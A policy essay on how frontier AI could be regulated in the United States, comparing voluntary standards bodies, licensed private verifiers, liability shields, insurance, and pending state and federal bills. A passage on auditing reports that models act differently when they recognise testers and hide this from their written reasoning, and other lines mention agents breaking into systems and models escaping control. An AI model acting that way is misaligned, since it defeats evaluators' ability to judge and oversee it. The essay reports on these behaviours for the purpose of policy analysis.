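Critics of the Standards Authority fear that legislators will treat it as a reason to do nothing. 李 quotes someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum as saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new institution, which may not solve the problem. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, similarly called the accord "no substitute for hard law" in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026), and pointed out that new generations of models now arrive only weeks apart.

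Voluntary schemes multiplied in the autumn of 2026. On 4 December executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies went to Buckingham Palace to launch a set of principles with King Charles III. The organisers did not design the principles to shape a future regulatory system, according to The National. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, reported that eleven weeks after Amodei first called for the frontier to slow down there were "no new laws, no real enforcement".

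It is hard to show that the voluntary schemes caused the delay. Congress had passed no general law for frontier models before any of the schemes existed, and Trump's opposition to regulation is enough to explain much of what followed. The leading developers have also kept asking for legislation, which suggests they did not want the authority to make a law unnecessary. Amodei wrote in his 30 November essay that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft told Axios the same week that there was no path forward without regulation.

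Defenders of the authority can also argue that it would improve a later law, because its tests would have been through several rounds of use before Congress decided whether to require them. California similarly adopted a kind of safety framework that companies had already tried. This is a real benefit, and waiting for a perfect federal regulator would mean losing it.

The benefit depends on the law eventually passing, and the White House has made that less certain by asking the companies to agree first. Each company can postpone regulation by disagreeing, and a company that expects to do badly under the tests has the strongest reason to. Congress could remove that incentive by setting a deadline. If the authority had not produced standards that a federal agency approved by then, the agency would write its own, perhaps less skilfully, and the companies would have to comply with them. Stockbrokers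 have faced a milder version of that threat since 1938, because the SEC has always been able to regulate them directly.

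## Private verifiers licensed by the state

A self-regulatory organisation belongs to the companies it regulates. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposed giving much of the same work to private regulators that are independent of the industry but compete for its business. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. American lawmakers call these regulators independent verification organisations (IVOs). By December 2026, they had put versions of the proposal into laws in Connecticut and California and a bill in the House of Representatives.

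Even Schmidt came to support a similar approach. Hadfield and Clark note that he argued in the Wall Street Journal in January 2024 for a regulatory market in AI testing companies.

### How a regulatory market would work

The government would decide what result it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It would then license several private regulators, businesses or non-profits, whose methods could achieve that result. Every company in the field would have to hire one. A private regulator could write rules for its clients, monitor them and, if the government authorised it, fine them. The government would audit the results and could suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that failed to achieve the required result.

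Clients could switch regulators, which would give each regulator a reason to offer a cheaper and quicker service. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an early version of the proposal, says regulators would not compete by being lenient, since all of them would have to satisfy the government that they were achieving public goals to hold a licence.

Hadfield and Clark apply the idea to the danger that frontier models could help someone make a biological weapon. The government would set a date by which every developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, whose staff try to make a model misbehave. A panel of experts would grant licences to companies whose testing justified "high confidence" that a model would not help terrorists produce certain toxins. At first the panel would have to judge for itself what "high confidence" required, but it could add more specific requirements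 as the science improved.

Hadfield and Clark accept much of the argument about expertise and speed. They describe a "technical deficit", in which governments struggle to turn legal goals into technical requirements quickly enough. But they also see a "democratic deficit", in which companies and standards bodies make value judgments that should belong to public institutions. Engineers can safely settle the dimensions of a screw thread among themselves, but Hadfield and Clark object when a standards body settles what counts as bias in AI, because courts and legislatures have spent decades working out what counts as discrimination.

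They would address the technical deficit with private money. A private regulator could pay market salaries, attract investors and build software to monitor its clients' models. It could also revise its tests without waiting for a new statute, because the statute would contain only the goal. Hadfield and Clark doubt that public employees would ever build such software, writing that "this is just not what the public sector is good at". Britain's AISI has found vulnerabilities that developers' own staff had missed, which suggests that this view is too pessimistic.

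They concede that a government would still need its own technical experts to judge the private regulators. Their proposal, like supervised self-regulation, therefore works only if step 2 is false or only partly true.

A private regulator could also hold licences in several countries. A developer might then satisfy several governments through one regulator, even if those governments had never agreed on a common standard.

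### Few customers and rare disasters

Private regulation does not fit frontier AI well. Hadfield and Clark expect that a government could watch five or ten private regulators more easily than 1,000 companies. That is true for companies that use AI to screen job applicants, but if only a dozen companies build frontier models, the government could watch them directly. Hadfield and Clark also warn that competition among regulators is hard to sustain when there are only two or three companies to regulate. With 12 developers and five verifiers, each verifier would have two or three clients, and losing one could cost it a third or half of its income.

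The government would also find it hard to judge verifiers by their results. Suppose a careful verifier's clients each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a lax verifier's clients each have a 1 in 100 chance. If each verifier has four clients for ten years, the careful one has a 96 per cent chance of a clean record (0.999⁴⁰), and the lax one still has a 67 per cent chance (0.99⁴⁰). By the time the government could tell them apart from results alone, a catastrophe would probably have happened.

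A government could count smaller, more common incidents, such as AI agents breaking into other companies' systems, but then a verifier would risk its licence by finding them. In practice the government would have to license verifiers based on their methods, as the panel in Hadfield and Clark's example does, and judging methods takes more expertise than counting accidents.

### Protection from lawsuits as a reward

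Participation is voluntary in Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote while a fellow at Fathom, an AI governance non-profit. Fathom has since turned the idea into model legislation, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

Under Ball's proposal, a government commission would license private bodies, and each body would publish its own safety and security standards. A developer that chose to join would have a yearly audit. In return, nobody could sue it in tort, the law of wrongful injury, over harm that other people caused by misusing its models. If a fraudster used a certified model to empty someone's bank account, the victim could not recover the money from the developer. The developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

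The protection would not cover harm from a developer's own use of its models, so OpenAI could have held a certificate in July 2026 and still faced a lawsuit from Hugging Face. This seems right, but it means the protection gives developers no extra reason to let verifiers examine internal models, where most of that summer's incidents began.

Ball thinks courts are even less suited than agencies to writing the first rules for frontier AI. Juries have no special knowledge of AI, and the order in which cases reach them depends on luck. He also compares AI to the telephone network, whose operators do not have to compensate the victims of fraudulent calls. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to help victims. Ball cites estimates that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches them, compared with 85 per cent under the American scheme for people injured by vaccines.

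Ball expects a specialised private body to know more about developers than a government agency would, though less than the developers themselves. It could also update its standards quickly. These answers to the claims about expertise and speed closely resemble Hadfield and Clark's, but Ball gives the public less control over what the standards are for. His commission would mainly check whether a private body was technically competent and would have no broad power to make rules. Legislators could set targets for the private bodies later, once they had more data. Until then, the bodies would decide how much care was enough, and the victims of misuse would lose a legal right because of a decision they had no part in.

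Ball suggests some ways to soften this. A legislature could limit the protection to incidents that cause less than, say, $500 million in damage. Or it could have courts presume that a certified developer took reasonable care and let victims try to prove otherwise.

A voluntary scheme also has to offer something developers want. Protection from lawsuits gives a developer little reason to join if it thinks courts are unlikely to hold it responsible for what its customers do. Hadfield and Clark avoid this problem by making participation compulsory.

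To stop developers from choosing the most lenient verifier, Ball would let the commission revoke that verifier's licence, which would immediately end protection for all its clients. Developers would then have a reason to avoid a verifier with careless clients. The threat becomes less believable as the verifier grows, because the commission would hesitate to strip half the industry of protection for one company's failure. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, points out that governments already avoid closing large accounting firms because too few would remain. He adds that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of only $745,000.

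### When the rated paid the raters

In both proposals, developers choose and pay their checkers, as they do under the White House accord. Credit rating agencies, which estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, have worked this way since 1970. Before then, they charged investors rather than the companies that issued the bonds.

In the years before 2008, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid agencies to rate them. Scholl writes that if an analyst thought a bundle did not deserve the top rating, triple-A, the bank could take it to a more lenient agency. The agencies typically gave triple-A to between 80 and 95 per cent of the value of a deal backed by risky mortgages. Moody's alone gave its top rating to 9,029 mortgage securities in 2006, an average of about 25 a day. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Moody’s Faulted for Chasing Market Share* (2010) reported that former Moody's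 analysts blamed the poor quality of its ratings on the company's pursuit of market share.

A US Senate subcommittee spent two years investigating the two largest credit rating agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's. Its report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, found that each had rated more than 10,000 securities backed by home loans in 2006 and 2007 and downgraded a substantial number of them within a year. On one day in January 2008, Standard & Poor's downgraded or issued warnings about more than 6,300 of these securities, as well as 1,900 securities that were more complex. By 2010 many triple-A securities had fallen to junk. The subcommittee called inaccurate triple-A ratings "a key cause of the financial crisis", according to HousingWire.

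Payment by issuers cannot fully explain the rating agencies' failure, because they had used the same arrangement since 1970 without failing on this scale. The mortgage securities were new and hard to assess, and a small number of banks brought the agencies a great deal of business. Frontier AI is also new and hard to assess, and its verifiers would get much of their business from a small number of developers.

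Hadfield and Clark treat the credit rating agencies as a warning about weak supervision. The law shielded the agencies from liability for their errors, and no public body properly oversaw them. A private AI regulator could at least lose its licence. But Scholl argues that the agencies' behaviour made commercial sense, because any penalty for lax ratings would come years later, while an agency that insisted on accurate ratings would lose business immediately. A verifier of AI models would face the same choice if the disaster it might prevent was several years away.

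Congress knew about the conflict of interest but did not remove it. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform after the crisis, had done little to change who paid the raters. The subcommittee suggested that the SEC rank the agencies by the accuracy of their ratings.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Better evidence comes from a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). State law already required many industrial plants to have a yearly pollution audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The researchers changed how auditors were hired and paid, then compared the results.

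The experiment covered 473 plants, about half of which carried on as before. For the other half, the researchers and the state's pollution regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians remeasured pollution at a random sample of these plants to check the auditors' figures. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

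Under the old system, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. Duflo and colleagues report that 59 per cent of plants broke the standard for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, but auditors put the figure at 7 per cent. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, mostly at the dirtiest sites.

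So private auditors can produce honest reports if they don't lose work for it. The experiment does not show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. A legislature that copied only one of them might get a much smaller effect.

Repeat measurements would be harder to arrange in AI than in pollution testing, where a second technician can put a probe in the same chimney and expect a similar reading. A second team can rerun a hacking test, but there is no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. CAISI could still repeat a random sample of each verifier's tests, and even an imperfect check would make it riskier to leave out an awkward result.

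Scholl has a different objection to random assignment. Verifiers that did not have to win clients would lose the incentive to develop better tests, and that incentive is the main reason for having a market. This is a real drawback, but a government could reduce it by assigning more work to verifiers whose findings held up when others repeated their tests. Verifiers would then compete on accuracy, much as the Senate subcommittee wanted rating agencies to. Developers would pay a levy into a central fund, as brokers pay fees to FINRA. The government would have to avoid reassigning verifiers too often, because they may need months to learn how a company trains its models.

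### Making insurers responsible

AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance as an alternative. A developer would have to buy cover for the harm its models might cause. It could still shop around for a lenient insurer, but an insurer that underestimated the risk would lose money.

Insurers would care about a disaster only up to the amount they had agreed to pay. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion in damage, and its developer has $1 billion of cover. The expected loss is $50 million a year for society but only $1 million for the insurer. A safety measure that cost $5 million a year and halved the risk would save society $25 million a year but the insurer only $500,000, so the insurer would have little reason to demand it. Insurance therefore suits ordinary cyberattacks better than epidemics, which could cause far more damage than a policy covers.

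Insurance might also be difficult to get. Insurers set prices from past claims, and frontier AI has few. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* describes how, in the 1980s, uncertainty about American liability law left makers of vaccines and aircraft unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to buy it at all. If insurers refused to cover frontier developers, a law requiring insurance would in effect ban their models unless the government agreed to share the risk.

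The insurance proposal also conflicts with Ball's, which would reward certified developers by removing some of their liability. Developers need insurance only for harm that someone can sue them over, so a legislature that wanted insurers to police misuse would have to leave developers open to lawsuits about it.

### Whether auditors can keep up

An independent auditor with the right incentives could still fail to understand the models. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that nobody has set a standard for a rigorous audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mostly need access to people. Chiodo thinks giving them a million documents is as useless as giving them none.

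Chiodo proposes that an audit team match the developer's team role for role, because auditors cannot check work that none of them knows how to do. On that view, auditing a frontier developer would require many of the scarce specialists whom developers and governments already compete to hire. Licensing more auditors would not create more of these specialists, although reliable demand for their work might encourage others to train.

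Auditors who work alongside a company's staff get to know the people who understand the models, but they may also become friends with them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", a danger that bank supervisors also face.

Verification is also difficult because frontier models behave differently depending on whom they think they are talking to. Transluce, one of the organisations that evaluate OpenAI, found this in August 2026, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones don't, which makes the change in behaviour harder for testers to notice. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field does not really know how to solve this.

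This is a good reason to doubt any certificate based on tests alone, but it doesn't favour self-regulation. Transluce found that models tended to be more cautious when they thought they were answering employees of an AI company, so a developer's own testers may see better behaviour than its customers do.

### What the states have enacted

Connecticut enacted the first pilot in spring 2026. Its consumer-protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) over several years. A developer certified by one of them could use the certificate in its defence in court but would not be fully protected from liability, according to AI Frontiers. Illinois's SB 315 makes audits compulsory. Virginia has told a state commission to study the IVO model.

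California's SB 813, a bill backed by Fathom, became law. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that Governor Newsom signed it together with a second bill, AB 1405, and quotes him and both bills' authors. Mondaq's *California's 2026 Legislative Session Wraps* (2026) also lists both as signed. AI Frontiers wrote that SB 813 had failed, but it was probably describing an earlier version of the bill. The version it described would have protected developers from lawsuits if they met standards set by an accredited private body.

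Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that SB 813 and AB 1405 were signed on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state grant IVO status to some of the auditors who choose to seek it. AB 1405 requires everyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law to register with the state from January 2029, and to keep their reports for at least ten years. They may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the client company in the previous 12 months.

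Neither law requires developers to be audited, though an audit may reduce a developer's liability if its system causes harm. The laws also keep the weakness of the old Gujarat system, in which the client pays the auditor. They bar auditors from having a financial interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, but they evidently do not count the client's fee as one, since they regulate companies that sell audits.

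The content of the audits may matter as much as the auditors' independence. An audit under these laws checks whether a company has the controls it needs to comply with state law. For a frontier developer, the main state law is SB 53, which requires it to follow a safety framework that it wrote itself. An honest auditor could therefore certify that a company had followed a weak framework. Certification under Responsible Care had a similar weakness.

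California may go further. On 18 September Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. It also raised the possibility of placing IVOs inside frontier companies and creating a "kill switch" for AI that the government would verify.

### The bills before Congress

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would apply the IVO model nationwide. It grew out of a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in June 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the draft covered companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each would have to publish a safety plan and hire a licensed auditor every six months to check its compliance with the plan. Auditors would have full access to the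 company's records, staff and systems, and a company that broke the law could pay up to $1 million per violation per day. This penalty is much heavier than California's maximum of $1 million per violation because it grows each day the violation continues.

The Commerce Department would oversee the auditors, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). The June draft would also have given CAISI a permanent basis in law and authorised $100 million a year for it, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported. That is more than the $84 million IFP thinks a capable centre needs, although Congress often spends less than it authorises. The June draft of the most prominent federal plan for private verifiers therefore included a large increase in public expertise.

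In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating AI model development. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) records objections from the union federation AFL-CIO and consumer groups. Two technology trade associations supported the draft.

Trahan has since been rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

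Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act, proposed in July, relies more on public testers. It would create a process for testing and verifying models, led by NIST, CAISI's parent institute, and would ban software designed to bypass AI safety controls, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

Anthropic began showing legislators its draft bill in October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes evaluators who would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each developer and its models. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. That rule would stop a developer from buying a particular finding, but the developer could still hire a different evaluator next time, which is how banks put pressure on rating agencies. An evaluator that found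 an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

| Proposal | Who sets the safety standard | Who tests or audits | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Each developer, in a safety plan required by law | Licensed IVOs, which developers hire | The commerce secretary, by emergency order |
| Trahan's revision, as reported | The same | The same, with added audits of AI systems that build new models | No change reported |
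| SAFE AI Act | A process led by NIST | A process led by NIST | No such power reported |
| Anthropic's draft | Each developer, in a published safety plan | The developer, then registered evaluators it may pay | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". An official can act quickly, which would matter if agents were already attacking other systems. But the same official could act for political reasons, and the confusion over Anthropic's models in June shows why developers might prefer to have a judge decide.

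Anthropic's draft would bar every other agency from suspending a model, and the judge could do so only to prevent more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. None of the incidents that developers have disclosed caused harm on that scale, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), though the judge would consider what a model might do next. Amodei's June plan also called for testing for automated research that could speed up the other dangers, but the draft doesn't include such research among its grounds for stopping a model.

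The word "imminent" in both bills could prevent the government from acting on the kind of danger that testing before release is best at finding. An evaluator may be able to show that a model would help an amateur make a pathogen, but not that anyone is about to try, and a court might require evidence of a particular plot.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic had said in June that states should keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law, so its position is consistent only if its draft is strong enough to meet that condition.

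A coalition of 20 organisations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Encode AI, had already asked the Senate for a federal law that would "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards. In its letter of 16 September, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the coalition also asked for compulsory independent audits and for states to remain free to add stricter rules.

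Trahan's revision goes a long way towards meeting the coalition's demands on audits and state law. But the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft let the developer set much of the safety standard. They adopt Hadfield and Clark's private verifiers without the publicly chosen outcomes that were meant to make them democratically acceptable. Warner's bill is closer to the coalition's demand because it would put a public institute in charge of testing.

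None of these bills is likely to pass in its present form. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to start again. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' Senate majority at 56 to 44. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Trahan's revision would still need some Republican support, and Trump could veto it.
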